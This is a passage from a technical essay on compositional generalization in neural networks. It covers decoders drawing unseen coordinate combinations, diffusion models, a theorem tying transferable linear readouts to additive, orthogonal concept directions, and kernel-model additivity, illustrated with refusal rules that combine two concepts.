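With both penalties, the matrices had clear bands along the axes, and the method also worked when the missing block was in a corner.

The second method keeps an ordinary decoder and adds training images that show one factor at a time. Each x value gets an image of a vertical stripe, with the y input set to −1 to mark it as absent, and each y value gets a horizontal stripe. A 28 by 28 grid needs only 56 of these images. After training on stripes alone, the network drew both stripes when given coordinates in the missing region, even though no training image had contained both. The stripes crossed in the right place but formed a plus sign instead of a spot. Adding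 some spot images from outside the missing region to the training data gradually turned the plus signs into spots.

The spots are necessary because the stripes don't show how to combine the factors. Suppose each stripe has brightness 1 along its center and 0 far from it. Adding the two gives 1 along both arms of the plus, while multiplying them gives 0 on the arms and 1 only where they cross. In the network trained on both kinds of image, neurons in the first layer responded along stripes, and neurons in later layers responded at small spots. Liang and colleagues suggest that the early layers add the factors and the later ones learn to multiply them.

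Adding stripes to the training set greatly reduced the data needed. For images N pixels wide, a network trained only on spots needed a number of examples that grew roughly as N³ to place at least 90% of its pictures correctly. With stripes, about 2N stripes and 7N spots were enough, which is 252 images for a 28 by 28 grid. The test measured position from a single extreme pixel, so a plus sign in the right place would also pass. The method also requires knowing the factors in advance and being able to make training images that show each one separately.

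An older fix gives the network even more help by supplying each pixel's coordinates as additional inputs. In *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to highlight the pixel at given coordinates, but left one quadrant of a 64 by 64 canvas out of training. Every x and y value still occurred in the other quadrants, but the networks got almost nothing right in the missing one. Even when the test positions were scattered at random among the training positions, the best network reached only 86% accuracy. With the coordinates added, accuracy rose to 100% on both tests, using about 7,500 parameters and 10 to 20 seconds of training. The network could then compare each pixel's position with the requested one, and that comparison works the same way everywhere on the canvas. The broadcast decoder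 of the previous section uses the same idea, but it failed once shape mattered as well as position.

The inputs were equally well separated in the networks that drew the spot correctly and in those that didn't. Both groups would get a perfect score for separation at that layer, so the score couldn't be used to predict which networks would succeed. The difference in outcome came from the later layers and the training data.

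### Replications and harder versions

Pokel and Grewe (2026), in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, repeated the spot experiment and found the same basic failure. As they added layers to their convolutional decoder, its error in the missing region rose relative to its error on training positions. This fits the idea that later layers undo the separation, although the ratio can also rise because a deeper network fits the training positions better. When they removed a ring of positions instead of a square, the error in the ring was 4.57 times the error on familiar positions.

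They also tested a decoder built by hand to keep x and y separate. For a single spot, its error outside the training region was 0.00002. When they trained it on single spots and then asked for two at once, the error rose to 0.0073, more than 300 times as high. A likely reason is that a product of one x profile and one y profile can't show which x belongs with which y. If both profiles have peaks at 5 and 20, their product has four spots, not two. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out the same weakness in sets of active features. Adding more x and y streams to the decoder didn't help, because training on single spots turned them into redundant copies.

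Pokel and Grewe's own design assembles a different weight matrix for each input from a library of small reusable parts. It showed the opposite pattern in this comparison, with an error of 0.004 for one spot and 0.00037 for two. An architecture can thus handle one kind of new combination very well and still do poorly on another.

The difficulty also depends on the format of the input. When Pokel and Grewe supplied the full 784-pixel picture instead of the 56-number code, every model could reproduce two spots easily, since it only had to copy its input. Liang and colleagues likewise attribute much of the mixing to the expansion from a small code to a large image. A classifier has no such expansion at its output, so these results are weaker evidence about networks that only have to name the factors. Liu and colleagues found that convolutional networks also had trouble with the reverse task,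 giving the coordinates of one white pixel in a picture. A small network missed by about five pixels on average in the missing quadrant, and a larger one failed completely. But the input there was an image, so the factors were not separate to begin with.

### Diffusion models

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their task is a toy and that applying its lessons to large models is still an open problem. The closest evidence from larger models comes from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with noise and removing it in small steps.

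*Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (Liang, Liu and Fiete, 2024), an earlier study of the same spot task, found that a diffusion model learned x and y together, even when the training data covered them unevenly. Later that year, *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, by Liang, Liu and colleagues, reported that such models do learn factorized, orthogonal representations. The 2025 paper suggests why good representations might not be enough, since its decoders needed more than perfectly separate inputs.

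*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how these models can produce new images without combining factors. The theory assumes that the network works from local parts of the image and treats all positions alike. It predicts that new images will be mosaics of patches from the training images. These predictions closely matched the outputs of trained models on four image sets (a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96). A mosaic can be a correct new combination if each factor affects its own part of the picture, as floor and wall color do in the previous section, but position and shape don't affect separate parts.

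Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested separation directly in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, using models with about 90 million parameters, nearly 300 times as many as Liang's main decoder. The tasks included drawing a sphere and a cube in requested colors, and drawing a given number of spheres in a given color. Each task paired two factors with ten values each, and the researchers removed up to 80 of the 100 combinations from training. The more combinations they removed, the less accurate the models were on the missing ones. When half the combinations were missing, the models' mistakes with colors and counts were usually close to the right answer, such as one sphere too many, but their mistakes about the angle between two objects had no clear pattern.

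The researchers then replaced the part of the model that encodes the request with one trained separately to keep the concepts apart. This improved accuracy on missing combinations only slightly in a convolutional model and more noticeably in a diffusion transformer, a newer design, but the transformer's accuracy still fell as more combinations were missing. Separating the concepts more cleanly at the start helped somewhat, but the rest of the model still didn't combine them reliably.

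Another approach trains one model on single properties and combines its outputs during generation. At each step, the model estimates the score, the direction in which a small change would make the image more probable. Adding the scores for two properties and subtracting the score for neither is meant to produce an image with both. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, argue that this often fails even when the calculation would be correct with perfect scores. The model had little training data near the new combinations, so it estimates their scores poorly. A method meant to correct a different error in the procedure can make the images worse. They conjecture that in some realistic settings no technique applied after ordinary training can efficiently solve this problem.

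According to *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), adding a continuous prediction task to the training of MaskGIT, an image generator, made its internal representations more separate and partly restored its ability to produce new combinations. MaskGIT still did worse than models whose main training objective was continuous. Both improvements followed from the same change in training, so the result doesn't show that the separation caused the better combinations.

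Large diffusion models can also generate combinations they have never seen. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) reports that a model trained on a known set of Flickr photographs could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination absent from that set. In SDXL, a larger model whose training data is not public, concepts were more separate in the internal features than in the pixels, and most separate near the middle of the network. Art style and content, for example, affect the same pixels but may have separate internal representations. Forced rendering in pixel space solved the spot task, but the SDXL result suggests that larger models may be able to combine some concepts without separating them in the output space.

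## When orthogonal directions are required for reading concepts

Most of the networks in the last two sections had to draw a picture. Recognizing what is in a picture is easier, and the case for separate directions is much stronger there. Uselis and colleagues assumed that simple readouts get unseen combinations right, and worked out what the activations must then look like.

### Three requirements and a theorem

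Take an encoder and leave it unchanged throughout. Inputs vary in k concepts. For a combination of values c = (c₁, …, c_k), call its activation z_c. A linear readout gives each value j of concept i a score, w·z + b, with its own weights w and offset b, and picks the value with the highest score. Someone trains the readout on a set T of combinations, where T may be any member of a family of "valid" training sets. Uselis and colleagues require three things:

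- **Divisibility.** For every combination c, there is some point in activation space that the readout labels c₁ for the first concept, c₂ for the second and so on. Otherwise it could never output that combination.
- **Transferability.** After training on any valid T, the highest-scoring value of concept i at z_c is c_i, for every concept and every combination, including those outside T.
- **Stability.** Any two valid sets T and T′ produce readouts with the same probabilities, p_i(j | z) under T = p_i(j | z) under T′, for every concept, value and input. The probabilities come from exponentiating the scores and dividing each by their total.

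Transferability implies divisibility. Stability is a separate and much stricter requirement. If one readout gives a picture a 95% chance of showing a cat, a readout trained on a different valid set has to give it 95% too.

The theorem covers yes/no concepts and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on the standard logistic loss. If all three requirements hold, the activations must satisfy

z_c = u_{1,c₁} + u_{2,c₂} + … + u_{k,c_k}

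(u_{i,1} − u_{i,0}) · (u_{j,1} − u_{j,0}) = 0 for any two different concepts i and j.

The first line is linear factorization, which means that switching concept i on adds the same vector whatever else is in the input. The second line requires the vectors for different concepts to be orthogonal, but it doesn't constrain the vectors for two values of the same concept, such as red and blue.

The result holds for two families of training sets. The first contains every set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Each set in the second has an anchor combination and the k combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. With ten concepts, there are 1,024 combinations, so each set in the first family contains 513 and each set in the second contains 11.

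### An example with three training points

The argument depends on how gradient descent behaves when a straight boundary can separate the two classes. The logistic loss then has no minimum, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers it a little more. The weights therefore grow without limit and only their direction settles, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that they settle on the direction of the widest-margin boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. This boundary crosses the midpoint of the shortest segment between the two classes at a right angle, where each class includes all weighted averages of its examples.

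Let a and b be vectors of length 1. Suppose an activation is 0 when neither of two concepts is present, a when only the first is, b when only the second is, and a + b when both are. We train a readout for the first concept on 0, a and b. The only positive example is a, and the negative class consists of 0, b and the segment between them.

If the cosine of a and b is zero or negative, the closest point of that segment to a is 0. The boundary then crosses a at its midpoint, so the readout outputs yes when an input's inner product with a is above 0.5. For the unseen point, the inner product is a·(a + b) = 1 + cosine. This is 1 at a right angle and 0.7 at a cosine of −0.3, so the readout is correct in both cases. At a cosine of −0.6 it is 0.4, so the readout wrongly outputs no. These errors occur when the cosine is below −0.5, which means the angle between a and b is greater than 120 degrees.

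With a positive cosine, the closest point lies partway along b, and the boundary tilts until it is parallel to b. Adding b then leaves the score unchanged, so the readout gets a + b right. But a different choice of three training points can go wrong:

| Point left out of training | The readout for a gets it wrong when the cosine is |
|---|---|
| a + b | below −0.5 |
| 0 | below −0.5 |
| a | above 0.5 |
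| b | above 0.5 |

So any angle between 60 and 120 degrees passes all four tests, but all four training sets give the same boundary only at a right angle, where the cosine is zero. At a cosine of −0.3, for example, training on 0, a and b puts the boundary at 0.5 along a, while training on a, b and a + b puts it at 0.2. Both readouts label all four points correctly, but they label an activation between the two boundaries differently.

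Similarly, whether additivity is required depends on whether the readout must be stable across training sets. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and move the fourth point from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1), so that it is no longer the sum of a and b. Readouts trained on any three points still label the remaining one correctly, but the boundary moves. It is at 0.5 along a for some training sets and at 0.6 for another.

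In a plain-language summary, Uselis and colleagues write that an AI that generalizes correctly has "essentially no choice" about this geometry. In the plane, however, the geometry can vary over a 60-degree range unless the readouts must also be stable.

That range shrinks when the vectors differ in length. If b is five times as long as a, the unseen point is at 1 + 5 × cosine, so a cosine of −0.12 lowers it to 0.4. Small overlaps also add up. Six other concepts, each with a cosine of −0.1 to a, would also lower the point to 0.4 if all were present. Nearly orthogonal directions may therefore be good enough for two concepts of similar strength, but not for a strong concept beside a weak one or for many concepts at once.

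### Why stability forces right angles

Uselis and colleagues argue that stability protects against fragile readouts. Without it, a boundary can pass arbitrarily close to the data, and retraining can divide the space in a completely different way. They constructed examples in which linear readouts classify every combination perfectly even though the activations are far from being sums.

The proof is easiest to follow with the small training sets of k + 1 combinations. In each set, exactly one combination differs from the others in concept i. This lone example must lie on the edge of the margin, where the widest-margin readout has a score of +1 or −1 by convention. Choosing a different anchor makes another combination the lone example. Since stability requires the same readout for every anchor, every combination must score exactly +1 or −1 for concept i, whatever its other concepts are.

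The weight vector w_i points along the shortest segment between the lone example and the rest. The proof must rule out that this segment ends at a weighted average of several examples. To do this, Uselis and colleagues compare two training sets whose anchors differ only in concept i. Both sets give the same w_i, so the two segments are parallel and equally long. Suppose each segment ends at an average that includes an example with a different value of concept j, with weight λ in one average and γ in the other. A positive weight would move the score for concept j away from ±1, and the segments can match only if λ + γ = 0. These weights can't be negative, so both are zero.

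Each segment therefore joins two combinations that differ only in concept i, and the difference between their activations is 2w_i/‖w_i‖² everywhere in the grid. This makes each activation a sum of contributions from the individual concepts. Switching another concept j adds a multiple of w_j and must leave the score for concept i unchanged, so w_i · w_j = 0 and the two directions are orthogonal.

All of this describes the end point of training, which real training only approaches. Soudry and colleagues found that the direction of the weights converges extremely slowly, only logarithmically in the convergence of the loss. Two probes trained for a realistic time may therefore not have reached the widest-margin boundary. Their weights are also still growing, so their probabilities can differ even if their boundaries agree. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that exact stability is an idealization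 and leave the approximate version to future work.

The converse is also true. If activations are sums with orthogonal shifts, readouts trained on any valid set are correct on the whole grid and identical to one another. The difference between any weighted average of examples with concept i and any weighted average of examples without it is the shift for concept i plus some multiples of the other shifts. Because the other shifts are perpendicular to the shift for concept i, they cannot make this difference shorter. The shortest segment therefore joins two combinations that differ only in concept i, and a training set needs just one such pair to place the boundary correctly. The small sets contain one for each concept by design. The large sets must also contain one, because the grid divides into 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in concept i, and any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations includes both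 members of at least one pair. With ten concepts, readouts trained on 11 well-chosen combinations classify the other 1,013 correctly.

This is a much better guarantee than anything in the drawing experiments, but its right angles result partly from how the readout learns. In the plane, a researcher who knows a and b can score activations by their inner product with a − cosine × b, which is perpendicular to b. At a cosine of −0.6, where the trained readout failed, the points 0 and b then score 0, while a and a + b score 0.64. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, had already proved a result of this kind for two concepts with n values each. If the activations are sums and the concept vectors are as linearly independent as sums allow, two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that labels all the others correctly.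 For ten colors and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100, with no condition on the angles. But the classifier has to be constructed from the concept vectors after solving for them, which ordinary training doesn't do.

### How many concepts fit

Linear readouts need activations with at least k dimensions to identify all k concepts in every combination. With yes/no concepts, each readout cuts the space in two along a flat boundary, and the cuts together must leave a separate region for each of the 2^k combinations. In fewer than k dimensions, k cuts produce fewer than 2^k regions. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts need eight. Concepts with more values have the same minimum, because the argument applies to any two values of each concept. Giving each concept its own coordinate achieves this minimum.

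CLIP ViT-L/14 has 768-dimensional image embeddings, so it can represent at most 768 concepts if all their combinations have to be readable. The embedding space has room for many more nearly orthogonal directions, and a model can use them if only a few concepts occur together, but then it can't keep every possible combination apart.

If a probe must give one fixed score whenever its value is present and another whenever it is absent, the minimum dimension for k concepts with n values each rises from k to 1 + k(n − 1). For ten concepts with ten values each, that is 91 dimensions instead of 10. Uselis and colleagues also optimized activations and readouts together, without an encoder, to find the smallest dimension that gave 99% accuracy on each concept. It was close to k with a CLIP-style loss and often about 2k with a SigLIP-style loss, which treats each value as a separate yes/no question.

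### Measurements on trained image encoders

Uselis and colleagues then tested how close existing encoders come to the ideal. They examined several generations of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and of DINO, which learns from images alone. The images came from a colored version of dSprites with six concepts, from MPI3D with seven, and from PUG-Animal, which shows 68 characters against 64 backgrounds in three sizes and three textures.

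The researchers found the vector for each concept value by averaging the activations of all images with that value. The idea comes from *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, by Trager, Perera and colleagues, which described the activations of vision-language models as combinations of a smaller set of "ideal words". The sum of the vectors for an image's concept values predicts its activation, and R² measures how much of the variation in activations these predictions explain. Before computing R², the researchers kept only the directions that linear probes for the concepts use, and rescaled them to have equal variance so that one strong concept couldn't dominate the result.

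| Measure | Trained encoders | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit (R²) | about 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the images |
| Similarity between vectors of different concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Similarity between vectors of the same concept | 0.53 to 0.55 | not given |

The similarities are average absolute cosines. The trained encoders had a better linear fit than the untrained one on every image set.

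A fit of 0.4 to 0.6 is far from what the theorem requires, and it is hard to interpret. After the rescaling, every direction counts equally, so a score of 0.5 could mean that all directions are half additive, or that half of them are fully additive and the rest not at all. In one of the paper's illustrations, activations that contain no information about the second of two concepts score 0.564.

A cosine of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees, which is close to orthogonal, but random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.03. Training made the concepts more nearly orthogonal than they are in an untrained network, where activations tend to vary along a few shared directions, but they still overlap more than they would by chance. Small overlaps add up quickly in the planar example, so cosines of 0.09 to 0.12 may not be negligible for inputs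 with six or seven concepts.

To measure accuracy on unseen combinations, the researchers trained one linear probe per concept on 10% of the combinations, tested the probes on others, and averaged their accuracy over the concepts. Encoders with a better linear fit had higher accuracy on all three image sets, and the untrained encoder had the worst fit and the lowest accuracy. The relationship held when they trained on from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where nearly all the models were close to perfect. It also held when they replaced the trained probes with the models' text encoders, using prompts such as "a picture of a desert".

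These tests vary in difficulty. The dSprites test is easy in the same way as Xu's random splits, because a random 10% includes about 180 images of even the rarest pair of values. In PUG-Animal, a given character and background occur together in only nine images, so a random 10% would contain no images of about 39% of such pairs. Averaging accuracy across concepts also hides some failures. A model that is 90% accurate on each of six concepts gets all six right only 53% of the time if its errors are independent.

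The correlation is across different models, and the text doesn't give a coefficient. More or better training data could easily give a model both a better linear fit and more accurate probes, without one causing the other. The 2025 study comes closer to an experiment because the researchers trained the same kind of network from scratch and varied how many combinations of two concepts were in the training data.

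| Combinations in training | Probes trained on all combinations | The network's own accuracy on unseen combinations | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Chance | Mixed |
| 25 to 75% | 100% | 60 to 80% | Becoming linear and orthogonal |
| Over 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most image sets | R² above 0.8, cross-concept similarity below 0.2 |

In the middle row, the information about both concepts is fully present, and a probe trained on every combination can read it. The network's own readout was trained on only some combinations and often failed on the rest. So the usual probing result, that a concept is readable, doesn't show that a readout will transfer to unseen combinations. Adding images without adding combinations helped little. With four times as many images, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. Adding combinations improved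 both the geometry and the accuracy, which agrees with the theory but doesn't show that the geometry caused the gain in accuracy.

Uselis and colleagues also built readouts for pretrained encoders from two combinations per value, as their earlier theorem allows. On each image set, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy for some concepts. CLIP did best on color and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. No model came close to the perfect transfer that exact sums would give.

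### Recognizing a combination and producing one

The inputs that Liang and colleagues gave their networks satisfied the theorem's conditions. In the one-hot code, for example, each input is the sum of a vector for x and a perpendicular vector for y. A linear readout could learn x from spots outside the missing block and also be right inside it. The networks still drew the wrong pictures inside the block. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns k separate questions that each depend on one concept.

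If a and b are perpendicular in the plane and a readout is trained at 0, a and b to detect whether both concepts are present, every training example is negative, so the data don't determine the answer at a + b. A readout for the first concept alone doesn't have this problem because it is trained on both positive and negative examples. A pixel deep inside Liang's missing block does have it, since the pixel stays dark during training and should light up only for coordinates that never occurred together. Training data can also leave a safety decision undetermined when it depends on two concepts jointly. Lippl and Stachenfeld have worked out which decisions of this kind a linear readout can extend to new combinations.

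The difference in task accounts for the contrast between Schott's readouts and Montero's decoder, but not for the results of Mahon and colleagues. They tested recognition without any decoder, and their autoencoders mostly failed at that too, so the encoder was part of the problem. The theorem takes the activations of all combinations as given and covers only readouts trained on them. It doesn't establish whether an encoder that has never processed a red square will place one at a + b. Uselis and colleagues list the fixed encoder as a limitation, because in practice a developer trains the encoder once, on a single dataset with gaps of its own. Even LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" or "melted apple".

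Encoders can sometimes generalize to combinations of factors absent from training. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), two factors were correlated in the training images and the models failed to separate them. The codes for unseen combinations still extended the grid formed by the codes for familiar ones, and the decoder could draw the new combinations. Montero's group found the opposite in 2022: the codes for unseen combinations shifted toward familiar ones, even though the factors had separate units. Angles measured on familiar inputs can't distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires encoding at least a few examples of the new combination and checking whether their codes land where the sum of the concept vectors predicts. Even then, the readouts only list the concepts in a picture, without showing which color belongs to which shape.

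## Which rules extend to unseen combinations by addition

Each readout in the previous section concerned a single concept, but whether to grant a request often depends on several concepts together. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) analyzed a simple type of network whose inputs already keep the factors separate. Given an unseen combination of two factors, the network can only add a value for one to a value for the other. Some safety rules extend correctly this way, but rules with exceptions usually don't.

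### Why kernel models can only add

A kernel model passes its input through a fixed set of features and trains only a linear readout on top of them. Its output for an input x is a weighted sum over the training examples,

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between x and training example i, and training determines the weights aᵢ. Very wide networks and networks that start with large weights behave approximately like this, because their internal features hardly change during training.

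Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share. The one-hot codes in the spot-drawing experiments have this property, and it still holds after the codes pass through a very wide network with random weights, so the theory also covers many nonlinear models. The assumption is meant as a best case. Since no value of a factor resembles another, a model can generalize only by recombining what it has seen.

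Take two factors, and let the similarity be κ₂ when both values match, κ₁ when one matches and κ₀ when neither does. If u and v never occurred together in training, no training example matches both, and the output is

f(u, v) = κ₀ × (all weights) + (κ₁ − κ₀) × (weights of examples with u) + (κ₁ − κ₀) × (weights of examples with v),

where each bracket stands for the total of those weights. The first term is a constant, the second depends only on u and the third only on v. For a combination that did occur in training, there is an additional term for that exact pair, which lets the model memorize any label. An unseen pair has no such term. With three or more factors, the model can also add values for smaller combinations it has seen, such as a familiar pair within an unseen triple. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this "conjunction-wise additivity".

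The kernel that Liang and colleagues used to explain their spot-drawing networks works the same way, because a + b − ab reduces to a + b when no training image matches both coordinates.

Some tasks cannot be written as a sum of this kind. In transitive equivalence, the model must determine whether two items belong to the same hidden group. If A matches B and B matches C, it should treat A and C as matching. For example, A and C could be in one group and D and F in another, with the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) all missing from training. The output should be positive for the first two pairs and negative for the last two. But if each output is the sum of a value for the first item and a value for the second, the outputs for (A, C) and (D, F) have the same total as those for (A, F) and (D, C), because both totals include A and D as first items and C and F as second items. One total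 would have to be positive and the other negative, so no choice of values can give the correct output for all four pairs.

Ranking looks very similar, but it can extend to unseen combinations by addition. A model can infer that A ranks above C from "A above B" and "B above C" by giving each item a numerical rank and subtracting one rank from the other, which is a form of addition.

### How learnable sums go wrong

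A model may learn the wrong sum even when a sum could solve the task. Gradient descent finds the readout that fits the training data with the smallest total of squared weights, which favors spreading an answer over many features. If some features respond only to specific pairs of values, they carry part of the answer, and that part is missing for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a "memorization leak".

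Suppose a model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4, but sees only pairs that include a zero. Let each single number account for 40% of the code and the specific pair for the remaining 20%. The model fits the training pairs perfectly and gets only two thirds of the correct sum on new ones, so 3 + 4 comes out as about 4.7. In general, it multiplies the correct sum by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

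where S is the share of each single number and p is how many numbers the model has seen paired with everything. Raising p from 1 to 4 raises m from 0.67 to 0.89. Only a code without any pair features, where S = 0.5, gives m = 1 in every case. Depth makes the leak worse in random networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity. As layers are added, features for the full combination gradually take over, until in the limit the network is a lookup table.

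The second failure, "shortcut bias", appears in a task with three factors, a context and two features. The context determines which feature decides the answer. A sum can solve the task if training included every context with every feature value, because the model can store one value for the context combined with the first feature and another for the context combined with the second. Each feature has six values, three pointing to category 1 and three to category 2. In the hardest version, training leaves out every case where the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1.

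This leaves 27 feature pairs in each context. Of these, 18 belong to category 1 in the first context, where the first feature determines the category, and 18 belong to category 2 in the second. The context alone predicts two thirds of the training labels, but it is wrong on every missing case. Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on those cases, depending on how strongly their features represented pairs compared with single values. When training left out four feature pairs per context instead of nine, the context predicted only 9/16 of the labels, and a much wider range of models succeeded. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to depth and nonlinearity could explain why studies have found conflicting evidence on the benefits of disentangled representations.

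They then trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on small photographs, using 20,000 to 40,000 examples per task. On the context task, a conjunction-wise sum predicted the convolutional networks' average outputs with an R² above 0.95. All three kinds of network did better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest. On addition, their outputs for new pairs were too small, but the shortfall was smaller when training covered more numbers or when the two images were farther apart.

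This is fairly good evidence that the theory describes more than kernel models, since these networks could in principle compute almost anything. But a sum could solve both tasks, so it's less surprising that the networks computed one. The theory also predicted the direction of the effects better than their size. The convolutional networks' features changed substantially during training, and the compression did not follow the formula exactly.

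Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested 1,800 autoencoders designed to separate factors, all trained on dSprites. Readouts from their codes behaved roughly additively when averaged over many tasks, and no readout systematically solved transitive equivalence. But the codes only partly met the theory's assumption about similarity. The theory also predicted smaller errors on addition when single factors had a larger share of the code, and this did not happen.

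### Four rules with identical geometry

The same limits apply to rules about two yes/no concepts. Let A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and let a and b equal 1 when the corresponding concept is present in a request and 0 when it is absent. The activations are (0, 0) with neither concept, (1, 0) with A only, (0, 1) with B only and (1, 1) with both. A developer trains a linear readout on the first three and tests it on the fourth. Positive scores mean "refuse". As in the previous section, the readout converges to the widest-margin boundary, scaled so that the nearest training examples score +1 or −1.

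**Refuse if A or B.** Suppose A is a request for someone's home address and B is a request for their password, with a and b equal to 1 when each is present and 0 otherwise. The model should comply at (0, 0) and refuse at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The closest point to (0, 0) on the segment between the two refusals is (½, ½). The boundary lies halfway between these points, at a + b = ½, and the score is 2a + 2b − 1. A prompt with both requests scores 3, so the model correctly refuses.

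**Refuse A unless B.** Let A be a request for dosing information about a dangerous drug, and let B mean that the user is a verified clinician. The only refusal in training is at (1, 0). The closest point to it on the segment between (0, 0) and (0, 1) is (0, 0), so the boundary is a = ½ and the score is 2a − 1, which gives B no weight. A clinician who asks about dosing therefore gets a score of 1, and the model wrongly refuses.

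A linear readout could represent this exception. The score 2a − 2b − 1 is right in all four cases, and training on all four would produce it. But the first three examples also fit "refuse whenever A", which needs smaller weights, so the model learns that rule instead.

**Refuse only if A and B.** Suppose A and B are questions about how to use two household chemicals, one each, that are harmless apart but dangerous together. The training data then contains no refusals, and the smallest weights that fit it give a constant score of −1, so the model complies when someone asks about mixing the two. Again, the linear rule 2a + 2b − 3 would work, but nothing in the training data favors it.

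**Refuse if exactly one.** An assistant should refuse to merge two files if exactly one of them is confidential, since merging could expose its contents. The training examples are the same as for "A or B", so the model learns the same score, 2a + 2b − 1, and wrongly refuses to merge two confidential files. No linear score can express this rule. Any linear score's values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but under this rule the first total must be negative and the second positive. This is the same contradiction as in transitive equivalence.

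| Rule | Learned score | Score with both | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2a + 2b − 1 | 3 | Refuse | Refuse |
| A unless B | 2a − 1 | 1 | Refuse | Comply |
| Only A and B together | −1 | −1 | Comply | Refuse |
| Exactly one | 2a + 2b − 1 | 3 | Refuse | Comply |

The activations in all four rows are the same sums of perpendicular vectors. As with the bell in the first section, we can't tell from their geometry which rule will extend correctly.

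In every row, the score with both concepts is the score for A plus the score for B minus the score for neither. A rule is additive if this calculation gives the right decision, and interacting if it doesn't. Exceptions, priorities and harms that arise only from a combination are all interactions, because the effect of one concept on the decision depends on whether the other is present.

Lippl and Stachenfeld use "additive" more broadly, for any rule that some sum can represent, so for them "A and B" is additive and only "exactly one" is not. The difference comes from their training data, which has many items of each kind and includes some of the pairs that should produce a "yes". If a model has learned to refuse questions about mixing each of the two chemicals with several others, it can give both chemicals high values and therefore refuse the new pair as well. More examples of this kind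 can help with the clinician and the chemicals, but not with "exactly one", which no sum can represent.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use the same arithmetic to identify birds and backgrounds in photographs. Their training data include waterbirds on water and landbirds on both land and water. In their encoding, the missing waterbird on land equals the landbird on land, minus the landbird on water, plus the waterbird on water. If the log-probability of an image is a sum of one term per attribute (plus a constant for each combination), their classifier extends to every combination that such a calculation can reach. They also prove that extending further is impossible. With only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, neither missing combination would be reachable. This is a strong result for recognizing attributes, but if the right decision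 depends on an interaction between attributes, calculating the fourth case by addition gives the wrong answer.

### Whether nonlinear networks do better

A nonlinear network can represent all four rules, and it could memorize the examples if all four were in training. If the fourth example is missing, pair features alone don't help. In the kernel used above for addition, identical inputs have a similarity of 1, inputs with one value in common have a similarity of 0.4, and inputs with nothing in common have a similarity of 0. The scores with both concepts are then 1.65, 0.47, −0.71 and 1.65, instead of 3, 1, −1 and 3. These scores are closer to zero, but the decisions are the same.

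Transformers can have a similar tendency. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) codes yes as +1 and no as −1, and writes each function as a weighted sum of products of its inputs, where a product's degree is the number of inputs in it. When several functions fit the training data, the models studied tend to learn the one with the least weight on high-degree products. The paper proves this for random-feature models and some linear networks, and reports the same tendency in experiments with encoder-only Transformers.

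One of their examples is a majority vote among three people, where the first two never both vote no in training. The lowest-degree function that fits is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2.

It matches the majority in every training case. If the first two vote no and the third votes yes, it gives (−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 1, so the motion passes with one yes vote out of three. The same principle gives the four safety rules scores of 3, 1, −1 and 3, as in the table.

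Abbe and colleagues report that this tendency can fade when each position attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models, and that very large learning rates can weaken it. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that it can fail when the inputs are coded as ordinary integers. A language model might therefore fill in the missing case differently, but these findings give no reason to expect the result to be correct.

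The best counterexample to the additive limit comes from networks whose features change a lot during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld produced this kind of learning by starting some ReLU networks with very small weights, and these networks solved transitive equivalence. Training favored using a few units for many pairs, so a unit that responded to (A, B) and (B, C) also came to respond to (A, C). Convolutional networks did this too when the two digits were far enough apart, but not when they were on top of each other. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) likewise concludes that deep networks' advantage on hierarchical tasks depends on features changing during training.

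These networks could learn the groups because their training data contained overlapping pairs, which the four-rule example lacks. A developer who wanted the clinician exception to extend to a new drug would need to include similar exceptions for other drugs in the training data, and the network would still have to learn features that group the drugs together.

### Exceptions can disturb the rule

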